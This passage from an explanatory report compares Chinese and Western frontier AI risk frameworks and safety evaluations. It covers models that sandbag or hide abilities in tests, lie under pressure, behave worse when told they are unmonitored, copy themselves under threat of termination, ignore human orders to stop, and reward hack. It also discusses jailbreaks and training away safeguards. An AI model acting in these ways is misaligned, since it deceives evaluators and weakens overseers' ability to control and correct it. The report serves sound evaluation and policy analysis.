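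Anthropic's findings on biology show that whether a model crosses a threshold can depend heavily on how the threshold is worded. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". But it judged that the model had not crossed CB-2, its threshold for help with novel weapons. A model can help a capable team a great deal and still not meet Anthropic's definition of such help. It can also need safeguards against people who want to make known weapons, because CB-1 has a lower bar. A reader who learned only that Mythos 5 was below CB-2 would get a more reassuring picture than the system card gives.

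### One invented model under four frameworks

The differences are easier to see if all four frameworks have to judge the same model. Suppose a company wants to sell access to a new model through its own servers, and its tests without safeguards find the following:

- The model can attack an ordinary company's network from start to finish without human help, but fails against well-defended critical systems.
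- It can guide someone with an undergraduate science degree through making a known pathogen, but gives experts little help with a new one.
- In conversation, it changes people's opinions more effectively than most human persuaders.
- It sometimes recognises a test and deliberately does badly.

The table applies each framework's criteria to these findings. The verdicts are estimates, and the organisations themselves might decide differently.

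| Finding | Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks ordinary networks | Yellow | No formal threshold | High | Threshold reached if the added harm would be severe |
| Helps a novice make a known pathogen | Yellow, or red if access is hard to control | Past CB-1, below CB-2 | High | Threshold probably reached |
| Changes opinions | Yellow | No formal threshold | Not a tracked category | Threshold reached only if the harm would be severe |
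| Hides its ability in tests | Yellow | Counts towards the risk of sabotage | A research topic, not a tracked category | Counts towards the risk of misalignment |
| Likely decision | Controlled access with stronger safeguards | Release with safeguards against weapons misuse | Release once safeguards in both High areas are adequate | Release if the safety case is accepted |

All four frameworks treat the biological finding as serious, but would probably let the company release the model with safeguards. They differ most on persuasion. Shanghai AI Lab put most of the models it tested in 2025 in the yellow zone because they could influence people effectively, whereas OpenAI dropped persuasion from its tracked categories in version 2 of its framework. The Chinese assessment would produce the most warnings, partly because it covers more subjects and uses a lower bar for its first warning, but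 it would not necessarily be more likely to stop the release.

If the model hides its ability in some tests, as the deception finding suggests, the company may have underestimated it in the others too, including the hacking test it failed. None of the four frameworks has a fixed rule for how far to discount those other results, so the verdict depends on how much the assessors trust their own tests.

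Suppose a later version of the model can break into well-defended critical systems without help. Under OpenAI's framework, the cyber verdict would rise from High to Critical, and OpenAI would need safeguards during development as well. Google DeepMind's version 3.0 has a single cyber level, so the verdict would stay the same if the first model had already reached that level. Anthropic's policy would still produce no formal cyber verdict, although Anthropic could restrict the model anyway. The Chinese verdict could move to red, depending on who would have access to the model and how well others could defend themselves.

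If the company instead published the weights, the Chinese companion text would apply. Tse and colleagues argue that an open-weight model should count as crossing a misuse threshold at a lower level of capability than a proprietary one, because the developer can no longer choose who uses it.

### Who has to follow these frameworks?

No law requires Chinese developers to use the framework from Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI, and there is little public evidence that any company has adopted it. Zhou Bowen, the lab's director, says on his Tsinghua University page that the 2025 test report was "adopted by international AI safety institutions", but does not name any. Even if some institutions use the lab's tests, that would not commit any developer to act on the results.

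Z.ai is the most plausible candidate. Three of its employees helped write the open-weight companion, which cites the staged release of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 as an example of good practice. But the companion does not say that Z.ai has adopted version 2.0 or accepted its red lines for future models. A company may be using the Chinese framework privately, but outsiders could not hold it to an unpublished commitment.

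The lab has used the framework, though mainly to judge other developers' models. Its 2025 report covered 18 models from Alibaba, DeepSeek, Meta, Mistral, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, but none of the lab's own. If the lab published a verdict on one of its own models and decided to delay or restrict it, that would be better evidence that the framework can constrain a developer.

Western policies commit the companies that wrote them, but those companies can rewrite them. Anthropic's removal of its pledge to pause is the best-known case. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that Google DeepMind also loosened its policy, though to a lesser extent, between versions 2.0 and 3.0. The company gave itself more discretion over when to update a safety case. It also allowed itself to justify a release on the grounds that the model would add little risk beyond that of models competitors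 already offer. The paper lowered the company's score for defining acceptable risk.

This comparison with competitors is defensible because holding back a model protects few people if an equally dangerous one is already available. But if every company reasons this way, each release makes the next one easier to justify, and the total risk can keep growing even if no single model adds much. Tse and colleagues raise the same problem for open-weight models and recommend that developers periodically review whether cumulative progress should change the threshold for release.

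California's law gives some Western policies legal backing, because large developers could be penalized for ignoring their own published frameworks. A Chinese company that adopted the Shanghai framework could abandon it without breaking any law specific to frontier AI.

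## What have Chinese safety tests found?

Shanghai AI Lab has published the most detailed Chinese tests. In July 2025 it put no model in its red zone and reported that none had crossed the early-warning line for hacking. But some models beat human experts on biology tests, and many answered dangerous questions they should have refused. The Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance has since ranked 18 models by safety, with Anthropic's Claude models at the top and DeepSeek's not far behind. CAICT added catastrophic risks to its benchmark in February 2026, but the first results it published did not cover them.

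These results are easy to misread because some tests measure what a model can do, some measure how often it refuses harmful requests, and others measure whether it lies or breaks rules when it has the chance.

The monthly number of safety papers by Chinese researchers also rose by about 60% between June 2025 and April 2026, according to Concordia AI. This increase reflects more research activity and doesn't measure how dangerous the models are.

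### The first Shanghai report

The July 2025 report by Shanghai AI Lab covers 18 models, including eight Chinese models, all from Alibaba or DeepSeek. The lab expressed the yellow line as a number for most tests. The table shows the main lines and the model that came closest to each one or went furthest past it. The averages for biology and chemistry are calculated from the lab's formulas and published scores.

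| Test | What it measures | Yellow line | Closest to the line, or furthest past it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking puzzles | Capability | More than 40% solved | DeepSeek-R1, 25% |
| Simulated attacks | Capability | More than 50 points out of 100 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 41.7 |
| Fixing biology experiments | Capability | Average error rate below 41.3%, the experts' level | o4-mini, 45% |
| Biological hazards | Capability and refusal, averaged | Safety score below 55% | Qwen-3-32B, 21% |
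| Chemical hazards | Capability and refusal, averaged | Safety score below 51.3% | QwQ-32B, 33% |
| Persuading people | Capability | More than 60% persuaded | Claude Sonnet 4, 63.1% |
| Lying under pressure | Willingness | Honest less than 40% of the time | DeepSeek-V3, 45.2% |
| Behaving worse when unmonitored | Willingness | Gap of more than 20 points | DeepSeek-R1, 22 points |

The lab called these lines preliminary. It set no numbers for the red lines on hacking, persuasion, deception and AI research, because it did not think current tests were realistic enough to show whether a model had crossed them. The finding that no model crossed a red line therefore means that the lab saw no sign of a crossing but could not rule one out.

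### Hacking

The hacking puzzles were 40 tasks from professional security competitions that require a model to exploit a flaw in a system to find a hidden piece of text. DeepSeek-R1 did slightly better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o4-mini, which each solved 22.5%. Almost every puzzle the models solved had taken the fastest human competitors less than 11 minutes. The models rarely recovered from a mistake. They could submit three answers per puzzle, but 83 of the 90 solutions were right first time.

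The simulated attacks were closer to real ones. The models had to break into machines with known flaws, pick out vulnerable machines among harmless ones, move through two linked networks and get past firewalls. DeepSeek-R1 had the best score of any open-weight model, but it was only 13.3. No model finished the attack on the linked networks or got past the properly configured firewall.

Both tests may underestimate what a determined attacker could get out of a model. In the puzzles, each model had one run and at most 30 messages. The lab also tested the proprietary models through their developers' ordinary interfaces, so a refusal would have looked like a lack of skill. The lab wrote in its chapter on hacking that it could not rule out that frontier models had already crossed the yellow line, but it left this caveat out of its summary.

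The lab calculated each model's safety score for hacking by subtracting its success rate from one, so a model that gets better at the puzzles becomes "less safe" by definition. The most capable models had the lowest scores, and the lab also concluded from this that there is a trade-off between capability and safety. The result shows only that generally capable models are also better at hacking. Likewise, the lab's warning that newer models are becoming less safe in this area means only that they are getting better at hacking.

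These results are more than a year old. Z.ai has since delayed releasing the weights of a model because of the model's hacking ability, so the 2025 scores are no guide to what Chinese models can do today.

### Biology and chemistry

The lab tested whether models could find a deliberate mistake in a laboratory procedure. Human experts found 38.4% of the mistakes. o4-mini found 45.1% and Claude Sonnet 4 found 44.6%, but DeepSeek-R1 found only 20.9%. DeepSeek-R1 did much better on a multiple-choice test about fixing failed experiments, where it scored 76.9%, the highest of the models, against 79% for the experts. But people working in a real laboratory don't have a list of answers to choose from.

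Another multiple-choice test covers knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon. All 18 models beat the experts' score of 60.5%. A small Qwen model that anyone could run on modest hardware scored 73.5%. All 18 also beat the experts on the equivalent chemistry test. In both cases the expert score comes from just two people, who worked without reference materials.

A low score on such tests would be reassuring, because a model that cannot recognise the right answer is unlikely to be much help in producing it, but a high score is much weaker evidence about real harm. The lab pointed to earlier studies in which models gave people no significant advantage over an internet search, even though GPT-4 answered 60–75% of the same kind of questions correctly. Someone trying to make a weapon also has to obtain materials and get experiments to work, which a multiple-choice test does not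 measure. Once every model beats the experts, the test can no longer separate the more dangerous models from the rest.

The test with deliberate mistakes is more informative because novices are most likely to get stuck when an experiment fails, but it is still a written test. The lab ran no trials comparing people with and without a model's help, which would give better evidence. It also did little to elicit the models' full abilities, and thought that with more elicitation they might already have passed its threshold for troubleshooting experiments.

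Refusal rates varied widely on a set of sophisticated requests about biological hazards. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused 95.6% of them, while DeepSeek-V3 refused 12.8%. The Chinese models generally did poorly on this test, and the best of them, DeepSeek-R1, refused 50.4%. A model from the French company Mistral also did poorly, refusing 18%.

Refusal rates depend almost as much on the questions as on the model. Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-72B refused 1.3% of harmful questions on one chemistry test and 53.8% on another. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash refused 4.2% and 75.4%, respectively. Reports of a model's refusal rate should therefore identify the test used.

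The lab then combined knowledge and refusal in one score. For biological hazards, it averaged the error rates on two knowledge tests with the refusal rates on two other tests. o4-mini had the highest scores on both knowledge tests and averages 49%, which puts it in the yellow zone. Refusing every harmful question would have raised its average to just over 55% and moved it out of the yellow zone, without changing what it knew. Combining the scores this way may be acceptable for a model that stays on its developer's servers, but it is misleading for an open-weight model because users can remove the refusals.

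### Persuasion

The persuasion test is the largest in the report, with 8,913 participants. They rated their agreement, from 1 to 10, with statements on subjects such as nuclear energy and self-driving cars, discussed the statements with a model, then rated them again. The model posed as a helpful assistant but had instructions to move people towards the opposite view. Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded with 63.1% of participants and Qwen-2.5-72B with 41.1%. About 15% of participants moved the other way with Claude and 28% with Qwen.

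Claude Sonnet 4 was the only one of nine models to cross the yellow line in tests with people. The lab still placed most models in the yellow zone because of further experiments in which another AI model, o4-mini, played the voter. In those conversations, Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded 93.7% of the time, and most other models succeeded more than 60% of the time. But the lab concluded that AI voters are easier to persuade than people and cannot simply stand in for them.

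The experiment with people also has gaps. The lab did not check whether participants kept their new opinions. It also reported no comparison with human persuaders, so it is hard to tell whether 63% is dangerously high or roughly what a good human debater would achieve.

### Deception and AI research

To test for lying, the lab first asked each model a neutral question to find out what it "believed", then asked again in a situation that gave it a reason to answer differently. A wrong answer counted as a lie only if it contradicted the first answer, which separates lying from ignorance. Claude Sonnet 4's second answer matched its first 93.5% of the time, compared with 50.9% for GPT-4o, 48.7% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 45.2% for DeepSeek-V3, so weak results were not limited to Chinese models.

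The lab tested for sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly, by telling each model what score to aim for on 200 general-knowledge questions and measuring how close it came. Because the models were asked to hit these scores, the test can show that a model is able to control its score, but not that it would hide an ability on its own initiative, which is the behaviour that worries TC260.

The name "uncontrolled AI research and development" is also misleading. The lab compared how each model behaved when told that its developers were monitoring it and when told that they were not. It did not test whether a model could do AI research, the ability that OpenAI's and Anthropic's thresholds are about. Attacks that spread a harmful request over several messages succeeded against DeepSeek-R1 13% of the time when it was told it was being monitored and 35% of the time when it was told it was not. Most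 other models showed little or no difference.

That 22-point gap is past the lab's yellow line, although the lab states in its summary that no model crossed the line in this area. The lab gave more weight to a second experiment, which it considered closer to real AI development. In that experiment, models judged the safety of answers, and DeepSeek-R1 showed no such problem. The report also gives the same two percentages for DeepSeek-R1 under simpler, single-message attacks, but that total is probably a mistake, because no individual method of this kind shows a gap of more than 19 points.

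### What the second report added

The second report, published by Liu and colleagues in February 2026, covers 13 newer models. Eight are Chinese and come from six of the seven main developers, all but DeepSeek. The lab added 17 scenarios to its simulated attacks, for a total of 32. It did not repeat the biology and chemistry tests, so its published results on those risks still describe models from mid-2025.

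Developers often adapt a finished model to a particular task by training it further on a smaller set of examples. In a new result, the lab found that if only 1–5% of those examples were flawed, the model could become dishonest in unrelated subjects as well. Reducing the share of flawed examples made models only slightly more honest.

The lab's result shows how easily training can go wrong, which is a practical warning for any company that trains models on user feedback or unchecked data, and for anyone who adapts an open-weight model. But the lab studied models it had altered itself, so the result doesn't measure how honest any model on the market is.

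Again using AI models as the audience, the lab found that recent reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, were considerably more persuasive than earlier ones. Extra training reduced the shift in opinion by up to 62%, apparently by making a model harder to persuade. That could protect AI agents that negotiate with each other but would not help a person talking to a persuasive model.

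The lab also tested agents that save memories and build their own tools as they work. Some picked up unsafe shortcuts and kept using them, and safety reminders in their instructions gave only superficial protection. However, the lab found no clear decline in safety among OpenClaw agents that took part in Moltbook, a social network for AI agents.

### Can models copy themselves?

Earlier studies of self-replication mainly tested whether an agent could copy itself. In its 2025 report, Shanghai AI Lab also tested whether an agent would do so without being told to. It put the agent in charge of a service running on a cluster of computers and let the service become overloaded. The agent could monitor its own performance and had the tools to start new programs, but its instructions never mentioned copying. The lab measured how often the agent noticed the problem, decided to copy itself, started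 the copies and checked that the service had recovered.

Most models stayed in the green zone and some reasoning models reached the yellow zone, but the significance of these results is open to dispute. An agent copying itself without instructions could be a step towards AI spreading beyond human control. It could also be routine maintenance, since competent engineers start extra copies of a service when it is overloaded. The lab had also given the agent the access and tools it needed.

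This experiment seems to support the sceptical reading better. The evidence would be much more worrying if an agent made copies after an explicit order not to, exceeded its allotted resources, or hid what it had done. The lab named all three as more serious risks.

In the 2026 report, the lab added a scenario in which the agent has limited resources and faces repeated threats of termination. If the agent copies itself under those conditions, the copying is harder to explain as maintenance, but the model may be imitating the many stories in its training data about AI fighting for survival. Imitation would still be a problem for the agent's operators, because the copy would use their computers.

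### How the Beijing institute ranks models

Tong, Zhao and colleagues (2026) present *ForesightSafety Bench*, the Beijing institute's attempt to cover almost every kind of AI risk. They criticise earlier evaluations, including Shanghai AI Lab's, for concentrating on known hazards and relying too much on existing datasets. Their benchmark has 94 risk categories in 20 groups, from hate speech and privacy to robots, scientific research and risks to human survival. Eight of the groups cover particular sectors, such as health care and finance.

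The institute tested 22 models with ordinary prompts and with five kinds of jailbreak. In the basic tests, it mainly measured the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that draw an unsafe response. This rate measures how well a model's safeguards work rather than how capable the model is.

In the overall ranking of 18 models, the Claude series was the safest. DeepSeek and GPT models ranked alongside it or close behind, while Gemini and Llama models were less consistent under attack. The results do not divide simply between Chinese and American models. An American company came first in a ranking by an institute that answers to the Beijing city government, which counts against the suspicion of national favouritism.

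A model family's rank can hide large differences within the family. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, a version tuned for long chains of reasoning, was more vulnerable than the standard DeepSeek-V3.2 on several measures. A preview of Gemini 3 Flash did better than Gemini 2.5 Flash. The Llama models looked robust when users asked for harmful content directly, but jailbreaks raised their attack success rate at least several-fold. Jailbreaks sometimes lowered the rate for the Claude models.

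DeepSeek's good ranking is surprising because Shanghai AI Lab found that DeepSeek-V3 refused only 12.8% of sophisticated requests about biological hazards. The institute tested a newer version, which may have better safeguards. Catastrophic and existential risks also make up only one of the ranking's 20 groups, so a model that reliably refuses to produce hate speech or expose private information can rank well overall and still give dangerous help with a pathogen.

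The results for each group of tests are more useful than the overall rank. Nearly all the models did well on basic content safety and in the sector tests, but much worse on tests involving autonomous agents, scientific research, robots, social manipulation and existential risks. Some agents pursued their goal so persistently that they ignored commands from humans trying to intervene. Models sometimes revealed restricted knowledge when asked ordinary-sounding scientific questions, and those playing strategic games began to bluff and deceive without being told to.

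Tong and colleagues suggest that developers have had longer to train models on the older content risks, and that many models have learned to avoid suspicious words without recognising harmful intentions. If so, the content tests that Chinese companies must pass before launch would reward models for avoiding suspicious words and would not detect their failure to recognise harmful intentions.

The institute has released the benchmark publicly, so others can check its results on open-weight models. But developers can also train on the questions, which would raise a model's rank without necessarily making it safer.

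### CAICT's broader benchmark and narrower results

CAICT's original 2024 benchmark covered harmful content, resistance to attacks, and safety in applications. Version 2.0 adds deception, loss of control, dangerous misuse, self-awareness in models, AI agents, and sectors such as energy, finance and transport.

CAICT has published much narrower results. According to Concordia AI, those from 2025 covered only hallucinations, in which a model presents false information as fact, and the security of coding models. So when CAICT gave its best-known verdict in July 2025, rating two of 15 Chinese models high risk, it was not warning that they could help make a weapon or escape control.

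Coding tests are still indirectly relevant to catastrophic risk, because a model that writes insecure code leaves flaws in its users' software that attackers can exploit later. But a model could be bad at writing secure code and still pose little threat as a hacker, since finding and exploiting flaws is a different ability.

The first results of 2026, on agents that run on personal devices, are closer to the new categories. The agents rarely produced harmful content, but many did not reliably refuse users' unsafe or malicious requests. This fits the Beijing institute's finding that models are better at avoiding forbidden words than harmful actions. Concordia AI wrote that it was unclear when CAICT would test all the frontier risks and publish the results.

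## How does China's frontier risk monitor measure change over time?

Concordia AI's Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform tests models from 15 leading developers, Chinese and foreign, and gives each model a Risk Index that combines its dangerous capabilities with its safeguards. In the first report, covering the third quarter of 2025, the index reached record highs for cyber attacks, biology, chemistry and loss of control. By May 2026, safeguards against misuse were improving, but safety against loss of control had stalled. Two months later, Concordia AI launched version 2.0 of the platform and reported that the indices had risen severalfold. Changes to the tests or the scale may explain part of the rise, but it is unclear how much.

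Concordia AI's platform was the first in China to track catastrophic risks over time, and the party newspaper People's Daily was among the outlets that covered it. A single round of tests, such as the one CAICT ran on 15 Chinese coding models, can't show whether models are more or less dangerous than their predecessors. CAICT's full results, published in November 2025, are still worrying. According to AI Safety in China, non-experts got working attack code in 32.7% of attempts, and 9.5% of the outputs could do real harm without any changes. CAICT also observed that Chinese evaluations focus on compliance with domestic laws and values, while foreign ones tend to emphasise frontier risks.

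### From test scores to a Risk Index

The platform covers American model families such as GPT, Claude and Grok, and Chinese ones such as DeepSeek, MiniMax, Alibaba's Qwen and Tencent's Hunyuan. Each model receives two scores in each of the four domains: a Capability Score for what it can do and a Safety Score for how well it behaves or resists misuse. Both come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks. The table shows the main benchmarks Concordia AI highlighted in the first report.

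| Benchmark | What it measures | Type | Result in the first report |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Cyber | Knowledge of cyber attacks | Capability | Best score rose from 68.9 to 88.0 in a year |
| CyberSecEval2 | Exploiting software flaws | Capability | Best score rose from 55.4 to 91.7 |
| CyBench | Solving hacking puzzles | Capability | Best score rose from 25.0 to 40.0 |
| BioLP-Bench | Finding errors in biology protocols | Capability | Four models beat human experts |
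| LAB-Bench, cloning | Planning DNA cloning experiments | Capability | Two models beat human experts |
| LAB-Bench, sequences | Understanding DNA and proteins | Capability | Best model 71.5, experts 79 |
| WMDP-Chem | Knowledge relevant to chemical weapons | Capability | Slight rise in a year |
| SciKnowEval | Refusing harmful biology requests | Safety | 40% of models refused more than 80% of requests |
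| SOSBench-Bio | Refusing harmful biology requests | Safety | 15% of models refused more than 80% |
| SOSBench-Chem | Refusing harmful chemistry requests | Safety | 30% of models refused more than 80% |
| StrongReject | Resisting 31 jailbreak methods | Safety | 40% of models scored above 80 |
| MASK | Honesty | Safety | Only four models scored above 80 |

The Risk Index rises with the Capability Score and falls as the Safety Score improves. The simplest formula with these properties would be:

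Risk Index = Capability Score × (1 − Safety Score ÷ 100)

Concordia AI's formula may weight the scores differently, but the simple version shows how such an index behaves. Suppose a model scores 80 for capability and 60 for safety. Its index is 80 × 0.4, or 32. If its developer raised the safety score to 90 by teaching it to refuse more requests, the index would fall to 80 × 0.1, or 8, even though the model would know as much as before.

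If the model had open weights and a user retrained it until it never refused, its safety score would fall to zero and its index would rise to 80. The index of an open-weight model therefore applies mainly to the version its developer released.

Concordia AI partly addresses this problem by scoring capability and safety separately, so readers can check which one moved the index. It also uses a "Risk Pareto Frontier", which doesn't depend on how the formula weights the scores. A model is on this frontier if no other model is both more capable and less safe. For example, a model that scored 60 for both capability and safety would drop off the frontier if another scored 70 for capability and 40 for safety. A third model with scores of 90 and 70 would join the second on the frontier because it is the most capable of the three.

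In the first report, most models on the frontier were reasoning models. Reasoning had raised their capability scores on dangerous tasks far above those of other models, but their safety scores were about the same.

### Record highs in 2025

Concordia AI measures change over time by tracking the highest Risk Index that any model has reached so far. In the year before the first report, this maximum rose by 50% for loss of control, 38% for biology, 31% for cyber attacks and 17% for chemistry. A 50% rise in the index doesn't mean that harm became 50% more likely.

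The cumulative maximum can never fall. The line would stay flat even if every developer replaced its riskiest model with a much safer one. That makes sense for open-weight models, because copies of an old model stay in circulation after a better one comes out, but less sense for proprietary models, which a developer can withdraw or protect with new safeguards. The maximum can also rise just because the platform starts covering another developer with a riskier model.

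The maximum doesn't show how trends differ between model families. Cyber, biological and chemical risk spiked early for DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax models, then declined. The GPT and Claude families stayed low in all four domains. But the risk of loss of control rose sharply for Grok, an American family, and biological risk rose steeply for Hunyuan, so the results don't divide neatly by country.

Two other evaluations provide a rough check on Claude's good result. The AI Safety Newsletter reported in late 2025 that Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest risk score of the frontier models on an American dashboard, and the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance ranked the Claude family first for safety. The evaluators used different tests, so an odd choice of benchmarks by Concordia AI is unlikely to explain Claude's position.

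Open-weight and proprietary models had broadly similar capability and safety scores, except in biology, where open-weight models scored notably lower. The most capable models were mostly proprietary.

### What the benchmarks miss

The average of the best scores on the three cyber benchmarks rose about 47%, from 49.8 to 73.2, while the maximum cyber index rose only 31%. Possible explanations are that different models held the three top scores and that the most capable models had better safeguards. An index that rises more slowly than capability can be a good sign, but only if the safeguards keep working.

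The best score on the hacking puzzles, 40.0, was at the yellow line that Shanghai AI Lab had set for similar puzzles. The two organisations may have given models different tools or numbers of attempts, so this doesn't establish that a model was about to cross the lab's line. But it shows that the lab's best result from July 2025, 25%, quickly became out of date.

The score of 91.7 for exploiting software flaws is less alarming than it looks, because a model can be excellent at one step of an attack and still fail to complete it. AI Safety in China describes PACEbench, a benchmark from Shanghai AI Lab and two partners, who argued that existing hacking tests were often too easy or artificial. They tested seven frontier models in 2025. Some models could exploit a single flaw, but they did much worse on networks with several machines, and none got past real defences such as web application firewalls.

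Questions from public benchmarks can also end up in a model's training data. This makes the model look more capable on knowledge tests, which raises its Risk Index, but it can also make the model look safer on refusal tests, which lowers the index, because the model has learned to refuse those particular questions. Nobody can therefore correct for these errors by assuming that the index is always too high or always too low.

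The platform uses the same benchmarks for every developer, which gives it the common standard that companies' own assessments lack. Because the benchmarks are public, outsiders can repeat many of the tests. Concordia AI is not wholly separate from the companies it scores, because it worked with Z.ai on the framework by Tse and colleagues. But even a fully independent monitor could not forecast harm from benchmark scores. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, quoted in Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published* (2026), warns of an "evaluation gap" between benchmark results and real-world risk.

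That gap is widest for loss of control. Concordia AI uses honesty as an early-warning indicator because a dishonest model may misrepresent its abilities or mislead people about its actions and intentions. It measures honesty with MASK, which works much like Shanghai AI Lab's test for lying. In the first report, 30% of models scored below 50 on MASK. But a weak model that lies is no threat to human control, and an honest one could still pursue its goal so persistently that it ignores an order to stop, as the Beijing institute has seen agents do.

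### Misuse and loss of control move apart

On 29 May, Concordia AI published the monitor's edition for the first quarter of 2026, the second for which it has reported a clear trend. It said risk trends were "splitting apart", with safeguards against misuse improving and safety against loss of control stagnating.

One likely reason is that developers know how to teach a model to refuse. They can collect dangerous requests, train the model to turn them down and test whether it does. Honesty is harder to train because a model that refuses more questions may lie just as often in its other answers. The same goes for the reward hacking that several Chinese developers have described.

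In November 2025, CAICT gave loss of control linked to human-level AI a "medium-low" priority because the harm, though very severe, seemed unlikely in the near term, but it still wanted long-term monitoring and technical preparation. If models become more capable while their honesty stays the same, that judgement about likelihood will need regular review, even if no benchmark can supply a probability.

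### The jump in version 2.0

Concordia AI launched version 2.0 of the monitor on 19 July 2026 at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. On 12 August it announced the results under the headline "risk indices rise severalfold as multiple models cross key threshold".

The headline doesn't identify the models or the threshold, and its meaning depends heavily on which threshold it refers to. If the threshold is human expert performance on a biology test, which four models had already beaten in the first report, crossing it is a useful warning but doesn't prove that a model could help someone make a weapon. If it is a yellow line in the framework that Concordia AI wrote with Shanghai AI Lab, crossing it would be a reason to restrict access. If it is only a level on the new index, its importance depends on how Concordia AI chose that level.

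A severalfold increase is also hard to explain by higher capability scores on the first report's benchmarks. The best model already scored 88.0 out of 100 on WMDP-Cyber and 91.7 out of 100 on exploiting software flaws, so those scores could rise by at most 14% and 9%. The hacking puzzles left more room for improvement, but even a perfect score would be only two and a half times the old best. If the index still worked roughly like the simple formula above, most of a severalfold rise would have to come from lower safety scores.

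Lower safety scores could mean that new models had worse safeguards or that Concordia AI had switched to harder safety tests. Suppose the invented model with a capability of 80 scores 90 for safety on an old set of jailbreaks and 60 on a tougher set. Its index rises from 8 to 32, although the model hasn't changed. Concordia AI had reported only two months earlier that safeguards against misuse were improving, so a sudden, general collapse in safeguards is not the likeliest explanation for lower scores in the misuse domains. A few new models with poor safeguards could still have raised the maximum index.

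Switching to harder tests would be sensible. Once models score above 90 on a benchmark, it can barely register further progress, so continuing to use it would give the false impression that the danger was levelling off. But changing the tests breaks the time series, because the new scores can't be compared directly with the old ones.

Statisticians repair such a break by measuring the same items both ways, so Concordia AI could score some older models with both versions of the platform. If an older model scored 20 under version 1 and 50 under version 2, the new method would have multiplied its score by 2.5. If the newest model then scored 80 under version 2, the rise from 50 to 80, a factor of 1.6, would reflect a difference between the models. Comparing the newest model's 80 with the older model's original 20 would show a fourfold rise that combines the two effects.

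The severalfold increase may already account for this, if Concordia AI rescored all the older models before comparing them. It would then be strong evidence of rapid change on the new tests. Without those rescored results, it would be wrong to treat the figure as a continuation of the 2025 percentages or to say that the danger from frontier models had multiplied in under a year.

### A monitor with deeper access

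The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on two years of tests by a government evaluator. UK AISI has studied more than 30 frontier systems since November 2023, and some developers give it access before release. UK AISI uses automated tests, simulated environments, attacks by human specialists and studies of how much a model helps real users.

| | Concordia AI's platform | UK AISI's trends report |
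|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Models from 15 developers | More than 30 systems, released up to October 2025 |
| Tests | Mainly public benchmarks | Many private tests, expert attacks and studies with people |
| Measure of change | Highest Risk Index so far | Best result so far on each type of task |
| Results | Show differences between model families | Show general trends, without ranking developers |
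| Can outsiders repeat the tests? | Often, using the public benchmarks | Not the high-risk ones, whose details are secret |

The difference is clearest in biology. UK AISI wrote more than 280 open-ended questions and kept them private, so models are less likely to have seen the answers in training. People with doctorates or equivalent experience scored 38%, and the best models did up to 60% better than that baseline. The institute also scored models' laboratory protocols for feasibility and had some of them carried out in a laboratory to check the scores.

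It then tested whether frontier models helped non-experts write a protocol for recovering a virus. Those who used the models had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible protocol, compared with a group that had only the internet. The uncertainty is large, with a plausible range of 2.8 to 7.9, and writing a feasible protocol is easier than carrying it out in a laboratory. Still, the result measures how much difference a model makes to its user, which Concordia AI's benchmarks cannot do.

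The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) also has a more informative way to measure safeguards than refusal rates, which is to measure how much effort its specialists need to jailbreak a model. Two models can have the same refusal rate even if an expert can jailbreak one in minutes and needs days for the other. AISI found a 40-fold difference in effort between two models released six months apart, though its specialists found weaknesses in every system they tested.

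For loss of control, the institute tests some of the abilities a model would need to escape, rather than relying on measures of honesty. Success on its simplified self-replication tasks rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. Models could sometimes deliberately underperform when asked to, but the institute had no evidence that they spontaneously tried to underperform or replicate themselves. A good monitor would track both ability and honesty, because a rise in ability with no sign of an attempt is a different warning from a fall in honesty.

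UK AISI acknowledges that its report may also underestimate what models can do. In its software engineering tests, agents with the best outside tools and instructions had success rates up to almost 40% higher than the same kind of model with a basic set-up. The report's "best so far" lines, like Concordia AI's cumulative maximum, cannot fall. This is less of a problem for measuring capability, because an ability that one model has shown remains possible, than for an index that also depends on safeguards. The report is also becoming out of date. It estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling about every eight months, but the institute's later cyber results have been above that trend.

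Secrecy protects the tests from leaking and keeps dangerous details from attackers, but it also forces outsiders to trust the institute's scores. Concordia AI's platform would be more informative for a company choosing between DeepSeek and Qwen, and UK AISI for a government deciding how quickly to prepare for AI-assisted attacks.

The two monitors could also complement each other. UK AISI has since estimated how far open-weight models trail closed ones on cyber tasks. NDTV reports a gap of four to seven months for Chinese models such as GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. If UK AISI found a new hacking ability in a closed model, Concordia AI would have perhaps half a year to add a suitable test before an open-weight Chinese model had the same ability.

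## How do Chinese developers handle the release of open weights?

Most leading Chinese developers let anyone download their models' weights. In August 2026 Z.ai became the first of them known to delay releasing weights for safety reasons, holding back GLM-5.3 for two weeks because of its hacking ability. Z.ai and Concordia AI have also written a framework for deciding when weights are safe to publish. In October the Chinese government proposed requiring an export licence to publish some advanced models, although it would normally grant the licence automatically.

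### What a developer gives up

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can watch for suspicious requests, close an account, fix a fault for every customer at once or withdraw the model. It loses these options when it publishes the weights. Copies that people have downloaded keep working, and anyone can modify them and pass them on. Tse and colleagues point out that a company that keeps a model closed can still release the weights later, but it can't undo a release.

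Users can also train the safeguards away. According to research that Tse and colleagues cite, a small number of harmful examples can undo a model's safety training, and an attacker can get the model to write those examples itself. Further training on ordinary datasets also sometimes weakens a model's refusals, so a company that adapts a model for customer service may unintentionally make it less safe.

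The largest models need expensive hardware, so mainly well-funded groups could tamper with them in this way. But if one capable team removes the safeguards and publishes the modified model, people without its skills can use it, provided they have access to a powerful enough computer.

Releasing open weights also weakens China's labelling rules. A company can label everything its own servers generate, but someone who runs the model on their own hardware can switch the labels off or train the model not to produce them.

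### What openness is good for

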